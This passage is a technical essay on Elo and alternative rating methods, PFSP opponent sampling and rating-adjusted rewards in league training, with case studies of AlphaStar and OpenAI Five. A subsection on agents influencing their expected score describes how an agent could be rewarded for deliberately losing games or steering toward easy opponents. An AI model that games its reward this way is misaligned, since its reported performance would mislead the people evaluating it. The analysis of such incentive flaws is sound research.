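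Lanctot and colleagues point out that it doesn't solve the problem of copies. The arrows can represent a cycle, but the rating r is still an average over the pool. In the rock-paper-scissors example, a second Scissors player still raises Rock's average log-odds to +95 Elo points and lowers Paper's to −95. A developer who uses the arrows to predict games but ranks the players by r would still put Rock first.

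Bertrand and colleagues propose a different model with two numbers per player. When the game has no cycles, one number is the player's strength s and the other, v, is what they call its consistency. The predicted log-odds are

v₁v₂(s₁ − s₂)

The stronger player is always the favourite, and consistency, v, determines by how much. A player with a high v beats weaker opponents heavily and loses heavily to stronger ones. The model can therefore rank all three players correctly in the example where player 1 narrowly beats everyone. The same two numbers can also describe a purely cyclic game if some values of v are negative. Bertrand and colleagues add further pairs of numbers for games that are only partly cyclic.

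They tested these models by hiding 20% of the entries in a payoff matrix and predicting them from the rest. Some of the matrices were artificial mixtures of a perfect Elo game and a perfectly cyclic one. The table shows the typical error on the hidden win rates, calculated as the square root of their reported mean squared error.

| Model | Pure Elo game | Three quarters Elo, one quarter cyclic | Pure cyclic game |
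|---|---|---|---|
| Elo (one number per player) | almost 0 | 10 points | 28 points |
| Bertrand and colleagues' model, one pair of numbers | almost 0 | 10 points | less than 1 point |
| Bertrand and colleagues' model, two pairs | almost 0 | 3 points | less than 1 point |
| Multidimensional Elo (three numbers) | 5 points | 10 points | 7 points |

In the mostly transitive mixture, Elo's predictions are wrong by 10 percentage points, and adding one more number per player hardly helps. Good predictions require four numbers per player. On matrices of pure noise, the models with more numbers predicted worse because they fitted the noise. They also gave no improvement in Connect Four or a small version of the board game Quoridor, and Bertrand and colleagues could not explain why.

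The other drawback is that these models may not produce a ranking. If the main pattern in a league is cyclic, they can predict individual games well, but they don't determine which agent to keep.

### Nash averaging

Nash averaging, also from Balduzzi and colleagues, deals with copies by changing the weights in the average. It uses a game in which two players each choose an agent, or a random mix of agents, and receive the log-odds that their choice beats the other's. The Nash equilibrium of this game is a mix that no other choice beats on average. If there are several such mixes, the method uses the one with the most evenly spread weights, which is unique. Each agent's score is its average log-odds against that mix.

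In rock-paper-scissors with a second Scissors player, the equilibrium still gives Rock and Paper a third of the weight each and splits the remaining third between the two Scissors players. Every player scores 0 with or without the copy. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that adding redundant copies never changes the scores.

In the imaginary league, the equilibrium puts 42% of its weight on the exploiter, 33% on the new main agent and 25% on the old copy. These weights arguably reflect the exploiter's importance better than Elo, which rates it the same as the old copy. But all three agents score exactly 0, so the method ranks them equally and gives a developer no basis for choosing which one to use.

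Nash averaging can also lose information about weaker players. When one player beats all the others, the equilibrium puts all its weight on that player, so everyone else's score depends only on their games against that player. In Bertrand and colleagues' example, players 2 and 3 each win 45% of their games against player 1. Nash averaging therefore gives them the same score, although player 2 wins 95% of its games against player 3.

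Small changes in win rates can also have large effects. Balduzzi and colleagues describe a case where A beats B, B beats C, and the games between A and C are almost even. If C is very slightly ahead of A, the three form a cycle and all tie. If A is very slightly ahead, A takes all the weight and B falls the equivalent of about 260 Elo points behind it. Even with 2,500 games, an estimated win rate near 50% has a standard error of one percentage point, so noise in a league's payoff matrix could easily determine which result appears.

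Lanctot and colleagues found similar problems when they applied Nash averaging to eight agents on 54 Atari games. One side of the imaginary game chose agents, and the other chose the Atari games to test them on. The equilibrium used only four of the 54 games, and four agents tied for first place. When they added human scores and a player that acted at random, the equilibrium again used four games, but only one was the same as before. They also object that the method needs scores on a common scale. That matters less in a league, where every entry is a win rate, but the other two problems also apply there, with opponents in place of Atari games.

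A pairing in which one side won every game has infinite log-odds, and such pairings are common in a league with weak old copies. Developers have to cap these values, and the choice of cap can affect the scores.

### Voting rules

Lanctot and colleagues instead treat evaluation as an election. Each game counts as a vote ranking the agents that took part, and a voting rule combines the votes into an overall ranking. They choose the voting rule based on the properties it guarantees.

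An agent that wins more than half its games against every other agent is called a Condorcet winner. In Bertrand and colleagues' example, player 1 is a Condorcet winner, but Elo can rank it second. In a related example from Lanctot and colleagues with five events, agent C beats each of its two rivals in most events, but Elo rates it level with agent A. This happens, for instance, if C beats A and B by three events to two each and A beats B by four to one, because A and C then both have six wins.

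The table shows some of the rules they compare, where m is the number of agents.

| Voting rule | Puts a Condorcet winner first | Unaffected by near-copies | If two sets of games agree on a winner, so does the combined set | Computing cost grows with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | no | no | yes | m |
| Copeland | yes | no | no | m² |
| Ranked pairs, Schulze | yes | yes | no | m³ |
| Kemeny–Young | yes | no | no | m! |
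| Maximal lotteries | yes | yes | yes | a polynomial in m² |

Borda's method amounts to counting head-to-head wins, so it ranks players in the same order as Elo when all pairs play equally often. Copeland's method counts how many opponents a player beats, regardless of the margin. Kemeny–Young chooses among all m! possible orderings of m agents, which is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20 agents, so a large league could not use it without approximations.

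No rule that always returns a definite answer can have both the first and the third property. Maximal lotteries avoid this limit by returning probabilities. They work much like Nash averaging, but the payoff is the vote margin between two agents instead of log-odds. Lanctot and colleagues recommend this rule and extend it to a full ranking by removing the winners and solving the game again for the remaining agents. Agents in a cycle tend to end up on the same level.

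If a league used raw vote counts, its rankings would again depend on the match schedule, because a pair that played ten times as often would count ten times as much within a cycle. Dividing each margin by the pair's number of games would fix this, but every pair would still have to play. Voting rules also don't give win probabilities, which matchmaking and rating-adjusted rewards may need.

The evidence that voting rules predict better than Elo is mixed. Lanctot and colleagues tested several voting rules on 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player game, between nearly 53,000 people. They ranked the players using most of the games, then counted how many pairs of players finished in the opposite order in the remaining games. Copeland's rule had the lowest error and was significantly better than Elo, while Borda's was significantly worse. Maximal lotteries, the rule they recommend, were not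 in this comparison, and the table of margins for that many players would have about 2.8 billion entries. The test therefore provides little evidence about maximal lotteries or about two-player leagues.

### The case for Elo

Most of the repairs for these failures need far more data than Elo does. A league of 888 agents, the size of the AlphaStar payoff matrix that Tang and colleagues used, has 393,828 pairs. Playing 100 games per pair would take about 39 million games, and the estimated win rate for an even match-up would still have a standard error of five percentage points. Elo needs only 888 ratings, updates two of them after each game with a few arithmetic operations, and can predict the result between players who have never met.

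Checking in advance whether a game is transitive enough for Elo would help, but it also takes a lot of data. Hamilton and colleagues propose an index that compares the size of the cyclic part of the log-odds with that of the part ratings can express. Values above 1 mean that the cyclic part is larger, and the imaginary league scores 2.4. In their simulations of rock-paper-scissors, the index took more than 1,000 games per pair to settle, although it gave a rough indication much sooner. They doubt that any method could work without a large dataset, because a test of transitivity can't be based on the assumption that the game is transitive.

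Results from human players mostly favour Elo. Bertrand and colleagues analysed 4.7 million online chess games between strong players and 1.7 million StarCraft tournament games. The main component of their chess model had no cycles once they kept only pairs with more than 80 games. StarCraft looked less transitive, even with more than 200 games per pair, but they still describe both games as transitive. They may somewhat overstate how transitive StarCraft is, because they combined games across the three playable races, which could hide cycles between races. Both datasets also come from experienced players, who have presumably dropped most strategies that are easy to beat.

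In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues propose that the strategies of a game form a shape like a spinning top. Height represents strength, and width represents how many cycles exist among strategies of that strength. The top is narrow at its upper tip, where there are few ways to play extremely well, and much wider in the middle. Lanctot and colleagues cite this paper for the claim that large parts of the strategy space in real games are "extremely non-transitive".

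If this picture is right, Elo should usually identify the right favourite between two agents at very different heights, because they differ mainly in strength. It should also work reasonably well among the very best agents. It should work worst among agents of similar, middling strength. A league in training contains many such agents, and its exploiters deliberately look for cycles. Comparing a finished agent with its early versions is therefore a much safer use of Elo than choosing between two rivals halfway through training.

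Payoff matrices from trained programs give this some support, but the answer depends on the game. Bertrand and colleagues applied their model to matrices that Czarnecki and colleagues had collected. The main component was transitive for Go and AlphaStar, whereas Blotto, in which players secretly divide their forces between battlefields, and Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker, are largely cyclic. The model's advantage over Elo was greatest in the largely cyclic games. AlphaStar's league still had millions of cycles, so a transitive main component doesn't rule out serious errors in individual pairings.

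The same picture suggests a risk in matching agents with equal ratings. These agents are similar in strength, so cycles decide more of their games. Elo predicts a 50% win rate for every such pairing, even those in which one agent would lose nearly every game.

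## What opponent selection and rating-adjusted rewards do to the training objective

Prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) avoids this problem because it chooses opponents by the agent's win rate against each of them, not by rating. Its sampling rule changes what the agent learns to do well. Some rating-adjusted rewards do too, but the most obvious one, subtracting the expected score, does not.

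### The PFSP formula

Let x be the learning agent's win rate against a frozen player B. In the version that Vinyals and colleagues used for AlphaStar, the league picks B as the next opponent with probability

f(x) / (sum of f over all candidate opponents)

where f is a weighting function that is never negative. They use two such functions:

f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p

f_var(x) = x(1 − x)

The first gives the most weight to opponents that usually beat the agent, and a larger p strengthens this preference. The second gives the most weight to even match-ups and equals the variance of a result that counts 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

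Suppose an agent has four possible opponents and beats them 95%, 80%, 50% and 20% of the time. With p = 2, their f_hard weights are 0.0025, 0.04, 0.25 and 0.64, which sum to 0.9325. The last opponent therefore gets 0.64/0.9325 = 69% of the games. The table compares this with other choices.

| Agent's win rate | Uniform sampling | f_hard, p = 1/2 | f_hard, p = 2 | f_var |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25% | 10% | 0.3% | 8% |
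| 80% | 25% | 20% | 4% | 26% |
| 50% | 25% | 31% | 27% | 40% |
| 20% | 25% | 39% | 69% | 26% |

Developers choose different values of p. DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, an open-source league in AlphaStar's style, uses p = 2 for main agents and for exploiters that target the whole league. McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026), in *FootsiesGym*, used p = 1/2 for a simple fighting game and kept 80% of the games for ordinary self-play.

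The choice matters most when a large pool contains only a few opponents that usually beat the agent. Suppose the pool has 99 old copies that the agent beats 95% of the time and one exploiter that it beats 10% of the time. Uniform sampling gives the exploiter 1% of the games, and f_var gives it 2%. f_hard gives it 4% with p = 1/2 and 77% with p = 2. Vinyals and colleagues make f_hard their default partly because exploits are "strong but rare", so an agent that trains against a uniform mixture can ignore them.

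They also note that playing only the hardest opponents can waste games against players that are far too strong, so they use f_var for struggling main agents and for the exploiters that target them. Similarly, if an exploiter in DI-engine has too low a win rate against the current main agent, it trains against older copies of that agent instead, weighted by f_var.

The league has to estimate x, and f_hard can make an overestimate permanent. An agent that beats a player 80% of the time has an 11% chance of winning all of their first ten games. If the league then estimates its win rate as 100%, f_hard gives that player a weight of zero, and PFSP never schedules the games that would correct the estimate. AlphaStar's developers guarded against this by running separate evaluation games to keep the payoff matrix up to date.

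### What PFSP maximises

Vinyals and colleagues describe f_hard as a smooth approximation of max-min optimisation, which maximises the agent's win rate against the opponent it does worst against. Fictitious self-play instead maximises the average win rate. Vinyals and colleagues give no derivation, but the following calculation shows in what sense their description is right.

On average, training on games against B moves the agent's parameters in the direction ∇x, which raises its win rate against B fastest. If the league picks each opponent with probability f(x)/Z, where Z is the sum of all the weights, the average update is

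(1/Z) × sum of f(x)∇x over all opponents

Now let F be the integral of f, so that f is the slope of F. By the chain rule, f(x)∇x = ∇F(x), and the average update becomes

(1/Z) × ∇(sum of F(x) over all opponents)

Z is positive, so it affects the length of each step but not its direction. The agent therefore always moves in the direction that increases the sum of F(x) fastest.

| Sampling rule | f(x) | What training pursues |
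|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | Maximise the sum of x |
| f_hard | (1 − x)^p | Minimise the sum of (1 − x)^(p+1) |
| f_var | x(1 − x) | Maximise the sum of x²/2 − x³/3 |

Under f_hard, the agent minimises the sum of its loss rates, each raised to the power p + 1. With p = 0, this is the same as maximising the average win rate. As p grows, the hardest opponent contributes a larger share of the sum, and in the limit it is the only one that counts. For the four opponents above and p = 2, the hardest one contributes 79% of the total.

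This protection against bad match-ups can greatly reduce average performance. Suppose an agent could have win rates of 90% and 10% against two opponents, or 30% against both. With p = 2, the two sums are 0.730 and 0.686, so the second option is better under f_hard, although the average win rate falls from 50% to 30%. That may be a sensible trade if future opponents will look for weaknesses, but it is a poor one if they will resemble the pool.

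The function f_var leads to almost the opposite trade when the agent is weak. Winning 40% of games against one opponent and none against another gives a higher total (0.059) than winning 20% against both (0.035). This suits an exploiter better than a main agent, because an exploiter needs only one weakness to attack.

The choice can matter a lot, as in the first section's rock-paper-scissors pool of eight rock players, one paper player and one scissors player. Under uniform sampling, the best policy is to always play paper, which scores 85% on average but loses every game against scissors. Under f_hard with p = 2, the best policy plays paper 61% of the time, rock 33% and scissors 6%. It scores 77% against the rock players and 36% against each of the other two, for an average of 69%. As p increases, the best policy approaches the Nash equilibrium, which scores 50% against everyone.

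Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show a similar result for language models that learn from answers marked right or wrong. Several common training methods all maximise an increasing function of the probability of a correct answer, averaged over questions, and differ mainly in which function they maximise. If we replace questions with opponents and correct answers with wins, that function corresponds to F.

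Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to the plain probability. A model flexible enough to answer every question correctly every time can achieve the best outcome under all of them. This argument is weaker in a league because an intransitive game may have no policy that beats everyone, as in the rock-paper-scissors pool. The choice of F then determines which opponents the agent learns to beat.

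The calculation assumes a fixed pool of players, but a league keeps adding players, so the objective keeps changing. It also assumes accurate win rates, but estimates lag behind the agent's current strength as it learns.

The sum also counts every copy of a player separately. In the imaginary league from the first section, the new main agent beats the old copy 80% of the time and the exploiter 30%. With p = 2, it plays 92% of its games against the exploiter. If the league contained ten identical old copies, that share would fall to 55%. PFSP therefore reduces the influence of redundant copies that the agent beats but does not remove it.

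The calculation also helps explain why f_hard can waste games. Under Elo's model, ∇x is proportional to x(1 − x), so an opponent's total influence on the agent's strength is proportional to x(1 − x)^(p+1). With p = 2, the influence is greatest for an opponent the agent beats 25% of the time. An opponent it beats only 1% of the time gets 1.7 times as many games but has less than a tenth of the influence.

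### Matching by nearest rating

A league can also favour opponents with similar ratings. Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Elo-Evolve*, do this for a language model that learns by competing with other models. A separate model judges whose answer to the same prompt is better. The probability of choosing an opponent is proportional to

exp(−|rating gap|/T)

where the temperature T controls how much a gap matters. If Elo predicts the win rates correctly, this weight depends only on x, so the calculation above still applies. The result resembles f_var, because the weight is greatest at 50% and falls on either side.

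T = 200 gives the four opponents in the worked example about 5%, 18%, 60% and 18% of the games. At T = 20, almost every game is against the evenly matched opponent. At T = 2,000, each opponent gets between 22% and 28%, which is close to uniform sampling.

When the ratings are wrong, the weights no longer depend on the actual win rates. In the imaginary league, the old copy and the exploiter have equal ratings, so the new main agent would maximise its average win rate against the two at any temperature, as it would under uniform sampling.

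Zhao and colleagues compared the three temperatures with a pool of three opponents. T = 20 produced the highest final Elo rating, about 2,400, compared with 2,300 for T = 200 and 2,000 for T = 2,000. But at T = 20 the model's win rate on the separate AlpacaEval benchmark fell from 50.8% to 43.6% late in training, after a single opponent had come to account for most of its games. T = 200 gave strong results throughout, and T = 2,000 gave consistently weaker ones.

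They attribute the fall to the dominant opponent getting worse. That is hard to reconcile with their set-up, because they generated all the opponents' answers before training began, so the opponents could not get worse. It seems more likely that the model had adapted too closely to one opponent. Either way, the highest rating did not coincide with the best benchmark result.

### Subtracting the expected score

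Developers can change how much each result counts instead of changing who plays whom. The simplest rating-adjusted reward is the actual score minus the expected score, S − E. A win gives a reward of 0.1 when E is 0.9 and 0.9 when E is 0.1. Subtracting E leaves the average policy update against each opponent unchanged, even though it seems to strongly favor beating good players.

The reward for a win is always 1 higher than the reward for a loss. If the agent raises its win rate by one percentage point, its average reward therefore rises by 0.01 against either opponent, just as it would with a plain reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

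The same point follows from how policy gradient methods work. After a game, they multiply the reward by ∇ log π, the direction that makes the agent's chosen actions more likely. The probabilities of all possible actions always sum to 1, so making some more likely makes others less likely, and ∇ log π averages to zero over the agent's own choices. Any number that is fixed before the agent acts therefore contributes nothing on average:

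average of (S − E)∇ log π = ∇x − E × 0 = ∇x

Mao, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, prove a more general version for tasks in which an outside process, such as the arrival of jobs at a server, affects the results. Subtracting a quantity that depends on this process does not bias the policy gradient, provided the process is independent of the agent's states and actions. In a league, the choice of opponent can be the outside process.

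E therefore does not have to be accurate. In the imaginary league, Elo's predictions for the new main agent are wrong against both opponents, but the average update against each one still points in the right direction.

Subtracting E changes only the noise in the updates. If the length of ∇ log π is unrelated to the result, the average squared update is proportional to the average squared reward. An accurate E reduces the average squared reward from 0.9 to 0.09 for an agent that wins 90% of its games, but only from 0.1 to 0.09 for one that wins 10%. The subtraction therefore helps most against weak opponents, where a plain reward pushes the agent after almost every game to repeat whatever it did.

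In one of Mao and colleagues' examples, an agent assigns incoming jobs to two servers. A baseline (the quantity subtracted from the reward) that took the actual job arrivals into account gave 50 times lower gradient variance and a 33% higher final reward than a standard baseline that used only the current state. A rating contains much less information than a full record of arrivals, so the gain from S − E is probably smaller.

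Many systems already have a better prediction to subtract than E, the pre-game Elo prediction. AlphaStar's training subtracted the prediction of a value function, a network that predicts the final reward from the current position. During training, this network saw the opponent's observations as well as the agent's own. When Vinyals and colleagues trained agents against a fixed set of opponents, agents whose value network saw the opponent's observations averaged an 82% win rate, compared with 22% for agents whose network did not. The network updates its prediction throughout the game, so subtracting E as well would add little.

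### Paying more for wins over strong opponents

Multiplying the reward for a win changes the objective. If a win over B is worth w and a loss is worth 0, the average update against B is w∇x, where x is the probability of beating B. Doubling w has the same average effect as playing B twice as often. More generally, the weight on an opponent is the reward for winning minus the reward for losing.

A small change to S − E can therefore have a large effect. Suppose a developer keeps the reward of 1 − E for a win but removes the penalty for losing. The gap between the rewards for winning and losing is now 1 − E instead of 1. If E matches the true win rate x, the weight on each opponent is 1 − x, which is f_hard with p = 1. Removing the penalty has made the objective emphasise hard opponents, while the original S − E reward left it unchanged.

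Using the opponent's Elo rating as the multiplier causes a different problem, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If two opponents are rated 100 and 200, a win over the second is worth twice as much as a win over the first. Adding 1,000 to every rating reduces the ratio to 1,200/1,100, or about 1.09. Bradley–Terry strengths, 10^(rating/400), avoid this because adding a constant to every rating multiplies every strength by the same factor.

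Changing how often an opponent is sampled is usually less noisy than changing the reward, even when the average effect is the same. Ten games against an exploiter give ten separate results to learn from, while one game with ten times the reward magnifies the luck in a single result.

An agent can also put more weight on hard opponents by learning only from its wins. Davis and Recht show that averaging the update over correct answers alone approximately maximises the logarithm of the success probability. In a league, the weight on each opponent would then be about 1/x, where x is the agent's probability of beating that opponent. An opponent that the agent beats 20% of the time would count four times as much as one it beats 80% of the time. But an agent would learn nothing from an opponent it never beats.

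### Dividing by the standard deviation

Some training methods also rescale results by how much they vary. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for language models, collects a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. A league could do the same with a group of games against one opponent. Elo-Evolve does something close to this by comparing each answer in a group with the same opponent's answer.

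Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, separate the effects of the two steps. Subtracting the group mean leaves the objective unchanged apart from a constant factor. Dividing by the standard deviation changes it. The standard deviation of a win-or-loss result is √(x(1 − x)), so in large groups the division multiplies the weight on each opponent by

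1/√(x(1 − x))

This factor is 2 for an even match-up and 4.6 when the agent wins either 95% or 5% of the time. It therefore gives lopsided match-ups more weight, which partly undoes f_var's preference for even games. Using both leaves a weight of √(x(1 − x)). The table shows the effective weights in the worked example, as shares of the total.

| Agent's win rate | f_var alone | f_var with division | f_hard (p = 2) alone | f_hard (p = 2) with division |
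|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 14% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 26% | 26% | 4% | 5% |
| 50% | 40% | 33% | 27% | 23% |
| 20% | 26% | 26% | 69% | 72% |

Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation would cancel f_var completely. The league would still play mostly even games, but the agent would maximise its average win rate, as under uniform sampling.

Small groups weaken the effect. If every game in a group has the same result, every reward equals the group mean and the agent learns nothing from the group. In groups of eight, this happens 66% of the time when the true win rate is 95%, but less than 1% of the time when it is 50%. Bay and Yearick calculate that groups of eight produce 54% of the large-group update at a 95% win rate and 93% at a 50% win rate. As a result, the division gives the lopsided match-up about 1.3 times the weight of the even one, rather than the 2.3 times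 the large-group formula implies.

They also estimated the effect on 215,608 maths problems with known solve rates. Dividing by the standard deviation raised very easy and very hard problems' share of the total gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%. With groups of eight, 44% would have been all correct or all incorrect. A league with many weak old copies could have a similar spread of difficulty, although PFSP would already avoid most games against them.

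*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) reports another bias that the division does not remove: on hard prompts, training gives too little credit to correct answers. This is consistent with Bay and Yearick's result for the group mean, which covers all groups, because the bias appears among groups that contain both right and wrong answers. A mixed group on a very hard prompt must contain at least one success, so its mean overstates how well the model usually does. A league that used small groups of games and kept only the mixed ones would likewise give too little credit for wins against its strongest opponents.

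### When the agent can influence E or its opponents

The argument for S − E holds only if the agent's actions don't affect E. If they do affect it, the average update becomes ∇x minus the gradient of the average E, so training rewards the agent for lowering its own expected score as well as for winning.

Rating-adjusted rewards can fail to discourage deliberate losses if the agent learns from its total reward over many games while its rating changes between them. Elo changes a rating by K(S − E) after each game, where S is the result and E is the expected score, so rewards of S − E add up to the total rating change divided by K. An agent that deliberately loses a game gets a lower reward immediately, but the loss also lowers E in later games, and the agent has regained the lost reward by the time its rating recovers. With a plain reward for winning, it would have lost that point permanently.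 The agent also gets no additional reward for remaining strong, because once its rating matches its strength, its average reward is zero at any level of play.

The derivation for PFSP is similarly limited, because it assumes that the agent learns only from how it plays its current opponent, not from how its results affect later matches. Suppose the agent in the worked example improves from 50% to 80% against the third opponent and stays the same against the rest. Under f_hard with p = 2, its win rate in training falls from 31% to 27%, because the league now gives it more games against the hardest opponent. If the agent learned from its total wins over many games, training could discourage that improvement.

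Zhao and colleagues' stated objective contains the same incentive. It is the policy's average win rate over a distribution of opponents that depends on the policy itself. Its full gradient has two parts, one from winning more often against each opponent and one from shifting the distribution towards easier opponents. They choose the opponent first and then update the policy on the results, so their training rule follows only the first part.

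Most league training does the same, since each game is a separate episode and a central program picks the opponent. The protection is weaker when an outer loop, such as population-based training, compares agents on their results over many games. That loop could favour an agent whose results get it matched with easy opponents, even though no single update rewarded that behaviour. Letting agents choose or decline opponents, as people on rated gaming sites often can, would remove the protection.

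## How three large training runs used ratings and chose opponents

In three projects from 2018 and 2019, a central program chose every pairing. The projects differed widely in how much they relied on ratings, with AlphaStar's league relying on them least and the capture-the-flag project most.

| Use | AlphaStar | OpenAI Five | Capture the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring progress | Elo | TrueSkill | Elo |
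| Choosing opponents | Win rates from the payoff matrix | Quality scores | Elo |
| Deciding which agents to keep | Win rates and time limits | One learning agent, so no rule | Elo |
| Reward | The result, plus rewards for following human strategies | The result and game events | Game events, with weights that changed during training |

### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II has three races, each with different units and strategies. Vinyals and colleagues trained twelve agents at once for 44 days, with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each race. Main exploiters target the main agents, and league exploiters target the whole league. Every agent started from a network trained to imitate human games. As the agents added frozen copies of themselves, the league grew to almost 900 players.

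A win was worth +1 against any of those players, so the league affected what an agent learned only through the choice of opponents. A central coordinator used the payoff matrix to choose opponents, with different rules for each type of agent.

| Agent | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | Reset to the starting network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% self-play, 50% PFSP against all past players, 15% PFSP against a shortlist | At fixed intervals | Never |
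| League exploiter | PFSP against all past players | After it beats every player in over 70% of games, or at a time limit | 25% chance each time |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or their past copies while it is weak | After it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or at a time limit twice as long | Every time |

The shortlist contains past main exploiters and old main agents that the current one can no longer beat. If it is empty, the 15% of games reserved for it goes to self-play. Suppose a main agent beats 890 players 90% of the time and ten shortlisted players 30% of the time. With f_hard and p = 2, those ten get 36% of the ordinary PFSP games, which is 18% of all games. The reserved 15% raises their share of all games to 33%.

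Main exploiters need easier opponents after a reset, because the reset returns them to a network that imitates people, which has little chance against a main agent that has trained for weeks. Under Elo's model, the learning signal is x(1 − x), where x is the win rate, so it falls from 0.16 at a 20% win rate to 0.01 at 1%. When an exploiter's chance of beating the current main agents is below 20%, it therefore plays past copies of them, apparently in half of its games, with f_var favouring the copies closest to its own level. Above 20%, it plays the current main agents.

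The resets keep the exploiters varied, because an exploiter that has found one weakness starts again from human play and may find another. Its earlier frozen copies stay in the league, so the main agents still face the old strategy. The 70% condition for league exploiters applies against every player in the league, so it presumably became harder to meet as the league grew, and more copies would have joined at the time limit instead.

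A league of 900 players has more than 400,000 pairs, but matchmaking needs only the win rates of the twelve learning agents against everyone else, about 10,800 numbers. Because these are the win rates that change during training, AlphaStar needed its separate evaluation games.

### AlphaStar's cycles and its Elo chart

Vinyals and colleagues based their Elo chart on a round-robin tournament of all the league's players. This avoided PFSP's skewed schedule, although the ratings still depend on which players are in the league.

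AlphaStar's Elo scale gives a player with a lead of d points a win probability of about Φ(d/400), where Φ is the bell-curve area from TrueSkill's formulas. A 200-point lead therefore means a 69% chance of winning, compared with 76% on the chess scale. The same win rate appears as a larger gap on the AlphaStar chart than it would on a chess scale.

The chart is less reliable for exploiters because they account for nearly all of the league's cycles, around 3,000,000 compared with around 200 among main agents alone. These counts almost certainly cover the whole league, although the published plot of the payoff matrix shows only games between Protoss players (one of the three races). If a third of the 900 players were Protoss, they could form at most about 1.1 million cycles, well below the 3,000,000 counted.

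A league of 900 players contains about 121 million sets of three, so roughly 2.5% of them form a cycle that involves an exploiter. The share is much smaller among main agents. Even if the league had only 100 frozen main agents, they would form 161,700 sets of three, and 200 cycles would be about 0.1% of those.

Each player in these cycles beats the next at least 70% of the time. The three Elo gaps around a cycle sum to zero, so at least one player is rated no higher than the opponent it usually beats. Elo gives that player at most a 50% chance of winning, although its true win rate is at least 70%. However well the ratings are fitted, Elo is therefore wrong by at least 20 percentage points on at least one pairing in each of the 3,000,000 cycles.

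Errors of that size would have made Elo a poor basis for AlphaStar's matchmaking. Elo would also have been a poor guide to which exploiters to keep, because the main exploiters performed worse over time. Vinyals and colleagues interpret this decline as a sign that the main agents were becoming harder to exploit. An outer loop that deleted low-rated players would have removed the exploiters just as they were helping to make the main agents more robust.

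As a further check on progress, they calculated a Nash equilibrium over all the players at each stage of training. It gave most of its weight to recent players. For example, one player entered the equilibrium when it joined the league on day 20 and stayed there until newer agents completely dominated it five days later. This method accounts for cycles, so it is better evidence than Elo that the agents were not cycling through the same strategies. However, it covers only strategies that some player in the league had found.

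### OpenAI Five's past versions

OpenAI Five trained only one policy, which controlled all five characters (heroes) on a team, and used no exploiters. The policy played against its latest version in 80% of games and against past versions in the other 20%. Berner and colleagues included past versions to prevent forgetting, which they call strategy collapse.

They chose among the past versions with a quality score. Version i has a score qᵢ, and the probability pᵢ of choosing it is proportional to e^(qᵢ). Every ten iterations, the current policy joins the pool with a score equal to the highest one there. If the agent loses to a past version, no score changes. If it wins, that version's score falls:

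qᵢ ← qᵢ − η/(N pᵢ)

Here N is the number of past versions and η is a learning rate, which they fixed at 0.01.

Dividing by pᵢ corrects for unequal sampling. Without it, the versions that the agent met most often would lose points fastest simply because they played more games. If xᵢ is the agent's win rate against version i, that version's average loss of points per game against the pool is

pᵢ × xᵢ × η/(N pᵢ) = ηxᵢ/N

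The probability pᵢ cancels, so each score falls at a rate that depends only on how often the agent beats that version.

Suppose the pool has 100 versions, and the agent beats one of them 90% of the time and another 50% of the time. The gap between their scores grows by 0.00004 per game against the pool. If the two scores start equal, the agent meets the harder version twice as often as the easier one after about 17,000 pool games and four times as often after about 35,000. If the win rates never changed, the sampling would work like f_hard with a steadily rising p, and the agent would eventually play nearly all its pool games against the hardest version.

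In practice, the win rates change, and the scores are slow to reflect this because they add up the agent's past wins. If the agent forgets how to beat an old version, that version's score stops falling but does not rise, so its share of games recovers only as the other scores fall. By contrast, AlphaStar's coordinator could react as soon as new evaluation games lowered the estimated win rate.

The correction also makes scores noisy for versions that the agent rarely meets. In a pool of 100, a win over a version with the average selection probability of 1% lowers its score by 0.01 and its weight by about 1%. If the probability is only 0.01%, a single win, even a lucky one, lowers the score by 1 and the weight by 63%.

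The scores also give a rough measure of progress. Early in training, the agent improved so quickly that it soon stopped playing old versions. Later, it played a much wider range of past versions, which Berner and colleagues take as a sign that its progress had slowed.

### OpenAI Five's rating scale

Berner and colleagues measured OpenAI Five's progress on a separate TrueSkill scale, because quality scores describe only how useful past versions are to the current agent. They played 83 reference agents against one another, most of them earlier versions of OpenAI Five, then estimated the agents' ratings and held them fixed. On this scale, an agent that acts at random is rated 0, a scripted agent that can defeat beginners about 105, and the version that beat the world champions 254.

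During training, a separate group of computers repeatedly downloaded the latest policy and played it against reference agents, rated within 10 points of it where possible. After 750 games, they recorded the policy's rating and moved on to the newest version, whose rating started at the previous version's mean. This produced a new rating about every two hours. The developers set TrueSkill's drift to zero, which suits a frozen policy because its skill doesn't change.

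Fixed reference ratings avoid several of the problems described earlier. For example, new copies of the agent cannot shift the scale, because no result changes a reference agent's rating. But the full scale still depends on adding up many small gaps. Berner and colleagues equate a gap of 8.3 points with an 80% win rate, so the distance from random play to the champion version is about 31 gaps of that size.

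The 80% figure is also lower than TrueSkill's formula predicts. With their settings, a player with an 8.3-point lead should win 92% of games if both players' skills are known. The 80% may come from actual games, in which case real matches were less one-sided than the formula predicts, or it may include uncertainty about one player's rating.

Changes to Dota 2 were another source of error. Berner and colleagues updated old agents to run on the newest version of the game, but those agents had trained under earlier rules and with fewer heroes. Newer agents had trained on the version used for the test. The team acknowledges that this inflated the newer agents' ratings, so part of the rise on their chart reflects familiarity with the current game.

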